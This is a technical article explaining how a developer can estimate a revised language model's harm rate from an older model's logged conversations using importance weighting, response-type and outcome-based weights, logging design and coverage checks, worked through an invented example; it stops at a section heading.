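# Estimating a new AI model's harm rate from an old model's logs with soft-match importance weights

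## The estimation problem and how reweighting solves it

Off-policy evaluation is a set of statistical methods for estimating how one decision rule would perform, using records collected under a different rule. Researchers usually use it to evaluate medical treatment rules, search engines and recommender systems, and have recently applied it to large language models. Typically, a model developer has logs of conversations between users and a deployed model, some record of which conversations led to harm, and a revised model it has not yet released. The developer wants to know the revised model's harm rate before any user talks to it. The harm rate is the share of the model's conversations or responses that would meet a fixed definition of harm.

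The standard tool is inverse probability weighting, which weights each logged conversation by how likely the revised model is to give the logged answer, relative to the old model. In the exact form, a conversation counts only to the extent that the revised model would give the same answer, which can leave almost no usable data when answers are free text. Soft-match weights also give some credit to logged answers that are close to what the revised model would say. This makes more of the data usable but adds some systematic error (bias). Judging that tradeoff requires knowing how well the exact method works, so the exact method comes first.

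### The quantity to estimate

A logged case has a context $x$, a response $a$ and a harm label $y$. The context is everything the model had to go on when it answered: the user's message, the conversation before it, the developer's standing instructions, anything stored about the user. The label is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it did not. Write $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ for the probability that the old model, the one that produced the logs, answers context $x$ with response $a$, and $\pi(a\mid x)$ for the same probability under the new model. If $h(x,a)$ is the chance of harm when response $a$ follows context $x$, the new model's harm rate is

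$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,h(x,a)\Big].$$

The raw share of harmful cases in the logs estimates this expression with $\pi_0$ in place of $\pi$, so it weights each kind of answer by how often the old model gave it. A dangerous kind of answer that the old model gave once in ten thousand requests barely affects this share, even if the new model would give it often.

The old rate is sometimes still a fair forecast. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used it as a naive baseline when they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Their method, which regenerates responses with the new model, beat the baseline in only 11 of the 20 categories, but it did so in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The old rate therefore works well when little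 has changed, but a developer who has just retrained a model to handle sensitive requests differently has no reason to expect so little change.

### Harm in the text and harm afterwards

Some harm is visible in the response itself, such as instructions for making a poison. A human annotator or a judge (an automated grader, usually another language model) can label it from the context and response alone. Williams and colleagues measure misbehaviour this way, as its prevalence under a fixed grader prompt. Other harm happens to a person later, such as when a user follows the advice, takes too much of a drug and ends up in hospital. The label then comes from a follow-up survey or an incident report, because the text alone is not enough to determine whether the harm occurred.

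For harm that a reader can see in the text, the developer can run the new model on old requests and grade its responses. The old labels are still useful because good labels are expensive. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes language models as a setting where text is cheap to generate but expensive to grade reliably, and *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) notes that human annotations tend to describe earlier models than the one being evaluated. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) is also motivated by the expense of labels, and studies whether feedback on one model's responses can be used to evaluate another.

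Fresh text from the new model can't show harm that happens later, because no user has received those answers or acted on them. Outcomes exist only for answers that real users received, and the old model wrote all of those. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) has similar data, with user ratings in place of harm. The ratings exist only for advice that the deployed coach gave, and only for turns that users chose to rate, so the estimate needs a further correction for that choice.

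Judge scores fall between the two. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) has the judge rate, from 1 to 7, how likely a response is to harm a particular user, so the judge is predicting later harm from text. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied a closely related rubric to 15,555 real health conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They treat the scores as measures of risk, not of realised harm. They also scored the conversations a second time, showing the judge what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, and about one in four conversations first rated safe were then rated unsafe for the person asking. A harm label therefore depends on both the context and the response, and if the log cuts the context short, the label can be wrong before any weighting is applied.

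### The running example

The calculations here and in later sections use one invented example. The logs hold 10,000 sensitive requests, each with one answer from the old model, and every answer is a refusal, guarded help or full help. Harm means later harm to the user, which the developer knows from follow-up. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model's shares of the three answer types are the same for every request, and the logs contain exactly the expected number of each kind of case.

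| Kind of answer | Old model | New model | Logged cases | Harmful cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 80% | 50% | 8,000 | 0 (0%) | 0.625 |
| Guarded help | 19% | 40% | 1,900 | 19 (1%) | 2.105 |
| Full help | 1% | 10% | 100 | 20 (20%) | 10 |

The old model's harm rate is 39 in 10,000, or 0.39%. The new model's is 40% of 1% plus 10% of 20%, or 2.4%, about six times as high. The rate is higher because the new model gives the dangerous kind of answer ten times as often, not because any kind of answer has become more dangerous.

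### Deriving the weights

The simplest case is a new rule with no randomness in it, one that always gives response $d(x)$ to context $x$. Medical protocols often look like this. Si, Stephens and Moodie (2025), in *Information Borrowing from Partially Compatible Trajectories for Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, study rules of the form "treat if the measurement is below a threshold". The weight is an indicator, equal to 1 when the logged response is the one the new rule would give and 0 otherwise, divided by the old model's probability of that response:

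$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}\{a=d(x)\}}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,y\right]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}\{a=d(x)\}}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,h(x,a)\Big]$$

$$=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(x,d(x))\big]=V(d).$$

The old model's probability cancels, and the indicator picks out the one response that matters. If the old model did something in one case out of five, each such case has to stand in for five. Suppose the new model in the running example always gave guarded help. The 1,900 guarded logs would each get a weight of 1/0.19, or 5.26, and the other 8,100 would get zero. The estimate would be 19 × 5.26 / 10,000 = 1%, which is correct, but 81% of the data would go unused. Si and colleagues identify this all-or-nothing inclusion rule as a source of inefficiency separate from the better-known problem of extreme weights.

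A language model usually samples its answers, so the new model is random too. The indicator gives way to the new model's probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,y\right]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,h(x,a)\Big]$$

$$=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,h(x,a)\Big]=V(\pi).$$

The ratio $w=\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_0(a\mid x)$ is the importance weight, and the estimate is the average of $w_i y_i$ over the $n$ logged cases. In the running example, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a refusal, 0.4/0.19 = 2.105 for guarded help and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for full help. The 19 harmful guarded answers contribute 40 to the weighted sum, and the 20 harmful full answers contribute 200. Dividing 240 by 10,000 gives 2.4%, which matches the new model's true rate even though the logs contain only the old model's answers.

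The example sorts answers into three kinds and uses the probability of each kind. For actual strings of text, the ratio is the product of a ratio for each token, and it varies much more.

### What has to be true

Each step of the derivation relies on an assumption. Lee, Arbour and Theocharous (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Embedded Spaces*, list three: consistency, conditional ignorability (no unrecorded common causes) and absolute continuity (overlap). Their notation also implies a fourth, that the distribution of contexts is the same for both policies.

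Consistency means that a response has the same consequences whichever model gives it. This holds almost automatically for identical text in an identical context, but it can fail for *kinds* of answer. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference*, a guide for medical researchers, requires that an exposure not have multiple "versions" with different effects, and full help from a more capable model may well be a different version. If 30% of the new model's full answers led to harm, compared with 20% of the old model's, the true harm rate would be 3.4%, but the reweighted logs would still give 2.4%.

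The next condition is that nothing missing from the logs influenced both the old model's answer and the harm. This is hard to meet in medicine, since a doctor may notice something that never reaches the chart. It is easier to meet with a language model, because the model's answer depends only on its input and a random draw, so a complete record of the input is enough. An incomplete record can bias the estimate. Suppose the old model gave full help only to users whose stored profile mentioned medical training, and the logs leave out the profile. The 20% harm rate then applies only to trained users. If untrained users come to harm in 40% of such cases, and nearly all users are untrained, a new model that helps everyone alike has a harm rate close to 4.4%, but the estimate is still 2.4%.

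Overlap requires that the old model had a positive probability of giving any answer the new model might give in the same context. If the old model had never given full help, the logs would contain no case of it to multiply by ten. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* notes that overlap is the only one of the three classical assumptions that an analyst can check directly against the data.

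The remaining assumption is that the mix of requests is the same after the release as it was in the logs, but there is good evidence that it drifts. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared batches of real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of about a million user queries to OpenAI models. Batches from different periods had an average similarity score of 0.54, while batches from different regions averaged 0.05, where values near 0 mean the batches are very different. So launching in a new country probably changes the mix more than a delay of a few months does.

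Users also respond to the model itself, which is more awkward because the release then causes the change. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), 1,893 people tried to reproduce a target image with an image generator. Those with DALL-E 3 came closer than those with the older DALL-E 2, and 49% of the gain came from people writing different prompts for the better model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports something similar for chat. Among 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the variety in each user's phrasing differed significantly between the last sessions with the old model and the first with the new one. Neither study concerns harm, but users may press harder on a model once they find that it refuses less.

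For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues could separate the effect of the change in traffic between releases from other errors. They compared the model's responses to conversations from its own traffic with its responses to conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic. Without the other errors, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. An error of that size would still leave 2.4% distinguishable from 0.39%, but it would make the .4 in 2.4% meaningless.

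### How precise the estimate is

Suppose that all four assumptions hold. The 2.4% is then right on average, and what remains is chance: another 10,000 requests would have given a somewhat different figure. The variance of a single weighted label is

$$\mathrm{Var}(wy)=\mathbb{E}[w^2y]-V^2=\underbrace{0.0084}_{\text{guarded}}+\underbrace{0.2000}_{\text{full}}-0.0006\approx 0.208,$$

and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.208/10{,}000}$, about 0.46 percentage points. A rough 95% interval runs from 1.5% to 3.3%.

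Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the 20 harmful full answers. Each one moves the estimate by 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.01 for an unweighted case. A count with an expected value of 20 commonly varies by 5 in either direction, and the estimate would have been 1.9% with 15 of these answers in the logs and 2.9% with 25.

A common refinement is to divide by the sum of the weights in place of the number of cases:

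$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

This is the self-normalised estimator. The weights average 1 in expectation, but not in every sample, and a sample with too many high-weight cases inflates the plain estimate. Suppose the logs happened to contain 120 full answers, 24 of them harmful, and 20 fewer refusals. The plain estimate would be 2.8%. The weights would sum to 10,187.5, so the self-normalised estimate would be 2.75%, a small correction in the right direction. Self-normalising also keeps the estimated harm rate between 0 and 100%, which the plain formula does not guarantee.

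The self-normalised estimator is a ratio of two averages, so it has a small bias that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) note in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that either estimator, plain or self-normalised, can have the smaller variance. Lee and colleagues' claims that the self-normalised estimator is unbiased and has a variance no larger than the plain one's therefore don't hold in general. In *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Jeunen and Gupta (2026) prove that another correction does at least as well as self-normalisation in large samples. This correction subtracts a constant from every label before weighting and adds it back at the end, with the constant chosen to minimise the variance. None of these methods increases the number of harmful logs. In the running example, the standard error is 0.46 points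 for the plain estimator, 0.45 for the self-normalised one and 0.42 with the best constant.

Analysts often summarise the quality of a set of weights by its effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 as a single case comes to dominate. Here it is $10{,}000^2/21{,}546$, or about 4,640. That sounds comfortable. The usual reading is that the weighted logs are worth 4,640 answers drawn directly from the new model, and 4,640 direct draws would give a standard error of 0.22 points. The actual figure is twice that, and a developer could match it with about 1,130 direct draws.

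The gap arises because the effective sample size formula uses the weights but not the outcomes. Elvira and colleagues show that the original definition compares two variances that both depend on the quantity under study, and that the approximations leading to the familiar formula remove that dependence. They give an extreme case in which the sampling distribution matches the target exactly. Every weight is then 1 and the effective sample size is the full $n$, yet the relative error grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. In the running example, the 8,000 refusals all have the same modest weight and do much to keep the effective sample size high, but none of them contains any harm.

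Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the size of its outcome before applying the effective sample size formula. Here the outcome is 1 for a harmful log and 0 otherwise, so only the harmful logs count. The 39 harmful logs have weights that sum to 240 and squared weights that sum to 2,084, so the outcome-specific effective sample size is $240^2/2{,}084$, or about 28. The relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{28}$, or 19%, and 19% of the 2.4% estimate gives the standard error of 0.46 percentage points.

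## Deciding what counts as a match

The running example matches answers by whether they are refusals, guarded help or full help. An analyst could instead compare the probability of each exact text, or of a decision the system recorded before answering, such as which tool to call. The choice of what to match affects how unevenly the weights are spread and what the analyst has to assume about harm.

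### Exact text

For exact text, the importance weight is a product of one ratio per token (a word or part of a word), and each ratio depends on the context and on the tokens before it:

$$w(x,a)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})}{\pi_0(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})}.$$

This version requires no judgement about which responses are alike, but small differences between the models multiply with each token. Under the old model, the ratio for each token averages exactly 1. Suppose its square averages 1.02 at every step, so the ratio typically differs from 1 by about 14%. The mean squared weight of the whole response is then $1.02^T$, which is about 7 after 100 tokens, 52 after 200 and 20,000 after 500. The effective sample size is roughly the number of logs divided by the mean squared weight, so it is about five for 100,000 logged responses of 500 tokens.

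If the logarithm of the weight is roughly normal, the median weight in this example is 0.007, and about 80 of the 100,000 logs carry half of the total weight. The largest weights are so rare that a sample of this size will usually miss them. An effective sample size calculated from the logs would therefore tend to be well above five, making the analyst think the data were better than they are.

The 1.02 is only illustrative, but the problem is well known. Xiang and colleagues warn that the probabilities of long outputs can become extremely small and their ratios very unstable, and they propose an estimator that avoids these probabilities. The same ratios appear in reinforcement learning when a developer trains a model on responses from a slightly different version. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes whole-response weights as usually intractable there because of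 their numerical range and variance.

One workaround in training is to weight each token separately, but *Beyond Precision* (2026) notes that this is still biased for the response as a whole. Each weight corrects the probability of a token given the text before it, not the probability of that earlier text. A harm label applies to the whole response, so estimating the harm rate requires the product of all the token weights or a coarser unit.

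### Response types

Let $t(a)$ be the type of response $a$. The weight for a type is the ratio of the two models' total probabilities of giving that type of answer:

$$w(x,t)=\frac{\pi(t\mid x)}{\pi_0(t\mid x)},\qquad \pi(t\mid x)=\sum_{a:\,t(a)=t}\pi(a\mid x).$$

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, developed the general method, which they call marginalised inverse propensity scoring. The type can be any set of features of an action, such as the genre of a recommended film. They show that the weight for a type equals the average of the exact weights over the old model's responses of that type. Averaging removes the variation within the type, and for a yes-or-no harm label the variance falls by

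$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x,t)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}\big(w(x,a)\mid x,t\big)\big],$$

where $h(x,t)$ is the chance of harm for that type of answer. In the running example, the mean squared weight is 2.15 however long the responses are.

Overlap is also easier to satisfy. Saito and Joachims give an example with three actions, one of which the old policy never takes and the new policy takes 20% of the time. That action has no exact weight, but the other two actions sometimes share its features, so the feature weights are all finite and the largest is 1.5. This matters for language models because the old model has almost certainly never written most of the new model's exact responses.

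In return, the analyst must assume that the response affects harm only through its type. Saito and Joachims call this assumption "no direct effect". In the running example, the assumption means that all guarded answers to a given request are equally likely to lead to harm.

In a simulation with 10,000 logs, the mean squared error of exact weighting was 1.4 times that of the marginalised weights when there were 10 possible actions, and 12 times when there were 5,000. A second test used 100,000 records from an online fashion store, where each action was recommending one of 240 items. The marginalised weights beat exact weighting in about 80% of resampled datasets, but only when a separate procedure chose which item features to use. With all the features, the two methods performed about equally well. Even 5,000 actions is tiny compared with the number of possible texts, so these experiments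 probably understate the gain in precision for language models. They are a weaker guide to the bias, because what makes advice dangerous may be harder to capture in a few features than what makes someone click on a shirt.

The analyst also has to estimate the probability of each type of answer, since nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible refusal. The simplest approach is to sample many answers to the same request from each model and count the types. If the old model gives full help 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 samples will contain no full answer, so the analyst has to pool similar requests or sample much more.

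Lee and colleagues do the pooling with a classifier. They mix samples from both policies and train it to predict which policy each sample came from, given the context and the action's features. The weight is the predicted odds that the sample came from the new model. In the running example, with equal numbers of samples from each model, 40 out of every 59 guarded answers would come from the new model, so the odds are 40 to 19, or 2.105, which matches the weight in the table. This method needs only samples, so it works even without recorded probabilities, but errors in the classifier become errors in the weights.

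### When a type hides a difference

Suppose detailed guarded answers are more dangerous than brief ones. Nearly all of the old model's guarded answers are brief, but half of the new model's are detailed.

| Kind of answer | Old model | New model | Logged cases | Harmful cases | Weight with three types | Weight with four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 80% | 50% | 8,000 | 0 (0%) | 0.625 | 0.625 |
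| Guarded, brief | 18% | 20% | 1,800 | 9 (0.5%) | 2.105 | 1.111 |
| Guarded, detailed | 1% | 20% | 100 | 10 (10%) | 2.105 | 20 |
| Full help | 1% | 10% | 100 | 20 (20%) | 10 | 10 |

Guarded help still has 1,900 logs in total, 19 of them harmful, so the estimate with three types is still 2.4%. The new model's true harm rate is 4.1% (20% of 0.5%, plus 20% of 10%, plus 10% of 20%). More logs would not correct the error, because the estimate would converge on 2.4%.

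Saito and Joachims derive a formula for this bias. Within each type, it compares every pair of actions $a$ and $b$, and adds up

$$\pi_0(a\mid x,t)\,\pi_0(b\mid x,t)\,\big(h(x,a)-h(x,b)\big)\,\big(w(x,b)-w(x,a)\big),$$

averaged over the contexts and types in the logs. For the guarded answers here, the two shares are 18/19 and 1/19, the difference in harm is −0.095 and the difference in weights is 18.9. Multiplying these together, and then by the 19% of logs that are guarded, gives −1.7 percentage points, which is exactly the gap between 2.4% and 4.1%.

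According to the formula, the bias disappears if the actions within a type are equally harmful, or if the new model has changed the frequency of all of them by the same factor. A developer can look for violations of the second condition without measuring harm, by running both models on the same requests and seeing whether the guarded answers have become longer, more specific or more technical. If they have, the developer can use the logs to check whether that property predicted harm under the old model. These checks cover only properties that someone has thought of, and Saito and Joachims acknowledge that it is difficult to verify from logged data alone that there is no direct effect.

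Using four types corrects the estimate in this example. The 9 harmful brief answers contribute 10 to the weighted sum, the 10 harmful detailed answers contribute 200, and the 20 harmful full answers contribute 200. The total is 410, which gives an estimate of 4.1%. The standard error rises from 0.46 to 0.77 percentage points because 10 logs now have a weight of 20 each, but that increase is worth accepting to remove a bias of 1.7 points. If detailed answers had been no more dangerous than brief ones, the extra type would have added variance without reducing the bias. In one of Saito and Joachims's simulations, the error was lowest when they withheld 4 of the 20 relevant features, even though this broke the assumption.

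Splitting the type works only because the old model gave 100 detailed guarded answers. Without them, the new type would have no logs to reweight.

In *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*, Shimizu and Forastiere (2023) call the no-direct-effect assumption unrealistic. Their alternative combines the marginalised weights with a model that predicts the outcome, and they prove that it is unbiased under weaker assumptions.

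### Weighting by the outcome

Types discard the details of a response that don't matter for harm. Taufiq, Doucet and colleagues (2023), in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, take this as far as it can go and discard everything except the outcome. Their weight is the ratio of how often an outcome occurs under each policy:

$$w(y)=\frac{p_\pi(y)}{p_{\pi_0}(y)}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[w(x,a)\mid y\big].$$

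The second equality means that the outcome weight is the average importance weight among logged cases with that outcome. Taufiq and colleagues prove that, when the weights are known exactly, the estimator that uses these outcome weights never has a larger variance than exact weighting. It also doesn't assume that harm depends only on the type.

With a yes-or-no harm label, it isn't one. The weight for a harmful case is the new harm rate divided by the old harm rate, so anyone who knew it exactly would already have the answer. In practice the analyst has to estimate it. For discrete outcomes, Taufiq and colleagues take the average importance weight among cases with the same outcome. If there are $n_1$ harmful logs and the analyst averages over those same logs, the estimate becomes

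$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\Big(\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{j:\,y_j=1}w_j\Big)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j:\,y_j=1}w_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_iy_i,$$

which is the ordinary estimate. In the running example with three types, the 39 harmful logs have an average weight of 240/39, or 6.15, and 39 × 6.15 / 10,000 is 2.4% again.

Taufiq and colleagues use separate data to estimate the weights. Doing that here, with 5,000 logs for the weights and 5,000 for the estimate, would be less precise than using the ordinary estimate on all 10,000. The standard error would be about 0.65 percentage points instead of 0.46.

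Their method did much better than exact weighting in several experiments with yes-or-no outcomes, but they had to estimate the old policy's probabilities in those experiments, and the method probably did better because it handles estimation errors better. One of their simulations is more relevant to a developer who recorded the probabilities. It had a continuous outcome score, and they gave every method the true importance weights and the same total amount of data. With 2,800 cases, the mean squared error was 0.045 for their method and 0.237 for exact weighting. With 12,000 cases, the two were about equal, at 0.047 and 0.044. The method therefore looks most useful for small datasets with graded outcomes, such as severity scores, where cases with similar scores can share information about the weight.

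### Recorded decisions

Some systems make an explicit decision before they write anything, and the analyst can treat that decision as the action. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* did this with a coach that chose a tool (none, web search, running code or email) and a style (concise or detailed) at each turn, giving eight possible actions. The weight was the product of two ratios, one for the tool and one for the style, whereas matching the exact text would have required a ratio for every token.

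The pilot had only seven students, who had 350 turns of conversation with the coach and rated 280 of them. The researchers clipped the weights at 50, counting any larger weight as 50, which affected at most one of the 350 turns. They scored each policy on a combination of user ratings, tool success and engagement. Using a tool at every turn had an estimated score of 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), and never using a tool had an estimated score of 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). These intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain.

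The averages also hid an apparent harm to one group. Among users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, constant tool use lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 on a standardised scale. With only seven users across four groups, at least one group had no more than one member. The result is therefore weak evidence about any particular group, but it is a reason to look at subgroups in a larger study.

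The researchers list the small, narrow sample as a limitation. They also had to reconstruct the old policy's probabilities from the logs, because the system had not recorded them. For the choice of tool, the reconstructed probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. For example, if the coach had chosen a tool 20% of the time and the reconstruction put it at 36%, a policy that always chose that tool would get a weight of 2.8 instead of 5. The analysis covers only single turns, and the researchers make no claim about a policy's long-run effects.

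This approach suits a developer who wants to change how a system makes such decisions but keep the same language model. A web search followed by that model's summary is then the same action under either policy. If the developer retrains the model, the system might still decide to search but write a quite different summary, which is the same problem as with the detailed guarded answers.

### What to log

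Recalculating probabilities later from the saved old model and text is risky, because the result can depend on the program that runs the model. In reinforcement learning, developers usually generate responses with one program and train with another. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, loaded identical models into two such programs and compared the probabilities of about 12 million tokens per model. For a standard model, the odds of a token differed by more than a factor of 2 in about one case in a thousand. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, they differed by more than a factor of 7.7 equally often. Small rounding differences can change which subnetworks the model uses, and the two programs used different ones in at least one layer at 92% of the positions checked.

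An error in one token's probability can ruin the weight of an entire response. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes tokens that had a probability above 0.4 when the model generated them but as little as 0.01 when the training program recalculated it. Using the second figure for the old model would make the weight 40 times too large. Small errors in the same direction also compound, so an error of 0.1% per token becomes 65% over 500 tokens. Yu and colleagues therefore require the raw probability recorded during sampling.

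*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists other reasons recorded probabilities can be wrong, including changes of model version, sampling settings, conversion between text and tokens, and selective retention of responses. The list also applies to deployment logs, where the developer needs the full context as well.

| What to record | Why it matters |
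|---|---|
| The probability of each token, from the distribution the system actually sampled from | A later calculation can give a different value |
| Temperature and any cutoff for unlikely tokens | These settings change the probabilities and can make some texts impossible |
| The tokens themselves, as well as the text | The same text can correspond to more than one sequence of tokens |
| The exact model version | An update during the logging period changes the old policy |
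| The system prompt, earlier messages and stored user information | Missing context can bias the estimate |
| Filters that blocked or replaced a response | The user may not have seen what the model wrote |
| Any deliberate randomisation and its probabilities | These probabilities go directly into the weights |

Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a set total probability, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. If the kept tokens total 90%, a token the model gave 9% had a 10% chance of being sampled. Tokens beyond the cutoff had no chance, so the old system could not have produced a response containing one. Overlap then fails for exact text, even if the model gave that response a positive probability before the cutoff.

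When answers are matched by response type, the weight depends on the probabilities of all answers of that type, so the token probabilities of one logged answer aren't enough to compute it. The developer has to either keep the old model available for sampling or sample several answers per request before retiring it.

### Designing the logging policy

A developer who plans ahead can also change what the old system does, for example by randomising between a refusal and guarded help on some requests. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) works out which probabilities give the most precise estimate. It studies content recommendation, where the outcome is whether a user streams the recommended item. In one simulation with 10,000 possible items, 1,000 observations from a policy that concentrated on promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000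 from a policy that chose items uniformly at random.

If the developer knows the new policy and the outcome rates, the best logging probabilities are

$$\pi_0^*(a\mid x)\propto\pi(a\mid x)\sqrt{h(x,a)}.$$

The logs should contain more of what the new policy will do often and more of what often leads to the outcome. In the running example with three types, logs designed this way would contain 47% guarded help, 53% full help and no refusals, since refusals never lead to harm and so add nothing to the estimate. The standard error would fall from 0.46 to 0.08 percentage points.

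It would also harm about 1,100 of the 10,000 users, compared with 39 under the old model and 240 under the new one. Douglas and colleagues prove that their best design always produces at least as much of the outcome as the new policy would. This rules out the design when the outcome is a user in hospital, though it would be welcome if the outcome were a user enjoying a song. Uniform randomisation, which they show is statistically the safest choice when nothing is known about the new policy or the outcome rates, would harm about 700 users here.

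A smaller change is easier to defend. Raising the old model's rate of full help from 1% to 2%, and lowering its refusal rate to match, would reduce the standard error to 0.33 points but cause about 20 more harmful cases. Giving the new model to 1,130 of the 10,000 users and combining their outcomes with the reweighted logs from the rest would give about the same precision, with about 23 more harmful cases. For a single new model, then, randomising in advance has little advantage over a small trial release.

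The case for it is stronger when one set of logs has to serve several candidate models. Douglas and colleagues show that the developer should then replace $\pi(a\mid x)$ in the formula with the square root of its average square across the candidates. If one candidate gives full help 10% of the time and another 2%, the value to use is 7.2%. This is above the average of 6% because the candidate that gives full help more often is harder to evaluate. The formula still requires a guess at the harm rates before logging starts. Douglas and colleagues recommend pulling uncertain guesses towards the average for that context, since a design based on noisy estimates can do worse than running the new policy. They also describe earlier work that limits how far the logging policy's results may fall below those of a baseline policy, and a developer studying harm would need a similar limit.

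## Checking whether the old logs cover the new model

The developer can't change how the old model chose its answers once the logs exist, so it has to check whether they contain enough of the answers the new model will give. Some kinds of answers may be missing because the old model could never give them, perhaps due to a filter or its sampling settings. Or the old model could give them but did so too rarely for the logs to be useful.

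### Never and hardly ever

Suppose the old model in the running example never gave full help and refused 81% of requests instead of 80%. The new model is unchanged, so its true harm rate is still 2.4%.

| | Old model gives full help 1% of the time | Old model never gives full help |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Effective sample size | 4,640 | 7,040 |
| Estimated harm rate | 2.4% | 0.4% |
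| Standard error | 0.46 points | 0.09 points |
| True harm rate | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The right-hand column has a higher effective sample size and a lower standard error because no log has a weight of 10 any more. A developer who looked only at those two figures would confidently report a sixth of the true harm rate. The 10% of answers missing from the logs could be entirely harmless or entirely harmful, so the logs are compatible with any rate from 0.4% to 10.4%.

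Suppose instead that the old model gave a full answer once in 100,000 requests. Overlap holds, and the estimate is right on average. But 10,000 logs have a 90% chance of containing no full answer, in which case the results are those in the right-hand column. If the logs contain one full answer, it has a weight of 10,000, and the plain estimate is 100.4% if the user who received it came to harm and 0.4% if not. The estimate averages 2.4% across all possible sets of logs, but no single set gives an estimate close to that.

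The data usually look the same whether full help from the old model was rare or impossible, but the remedies differ. If it was rare, more logs will improve the estimate, though the developer would need 10 million to collect the 100 full answers in the original example. If it was impossible, more logs only make the wrong estimate more precise. Sampling the old model another 10,000 times probably won't show which is true. Knowing how the system worked might, for example if a filter replaced every full answer before the user saw it.

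### The average weight

The average weight is the only figure in the table that gives the problem away. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)>0}\pi(a\mid x)\Big]=1-u,$$

where $u$ is the share of the new model's answers that the old model could never have given in the same context. An average of 0.9 therefore means that about 10% of the new model's answers have no counterpart in the logs. The calculation needs no harm labels, so a developer can do it first.

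The average weight is only a rough check on coverage. In the original running example, its standard error is 0.011, so a shortfall of 0.02 from 1 could easily be chance. An average close to 1 therefore doesn't rule out a kind of answer that is missing from the old logs and makes up 2% of the new model's output. If such answers led to harm 20% of the time, they would add 0.4 percentage points to the harm rate.

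The average weight should also be close to 1 within any group of requests, and checking groups separately often reveals more. Suppose questions about drug doses are 5% of requests and are the only ones where the old model refused to give full help. The overall average would fall to 0.995, which looks fine. If there are 500 of these questions, their average would be about 0.9, almost four standard errors below 1.

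The developer has to use the raw weights for this check, because self-normalisation and similar methods rescale the weights to average exactly 1 whatever the logs contain. If only the final estimates are available, dividing the plain estimate by the self-normalised one gives the average weight. In the right-hand column of the table, these estimates are 0.40% and 0.44%, so the average weight is about 0.9.

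For exact text, the average weight can fall far below 1 even when overlap holds. In the earlier illustration, the squared ratio for each token averages 1.02. If the logarithm of the weight is again roughly normal and responses are 2,000 tokens long, the average of 100,000 weights would usually be below 0.1, because the logs would lack the responses with the largest weights. Xiang and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation with 1,000 labelled cases. When the two policies were very different, nearly all the weights were close to zero, and the correction they were meant to supply almost vanished. With a harm label, the plain estimate would also be close to zero, so poor coverage would usually make a new model look safe.

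### Exact-text weights on real responses

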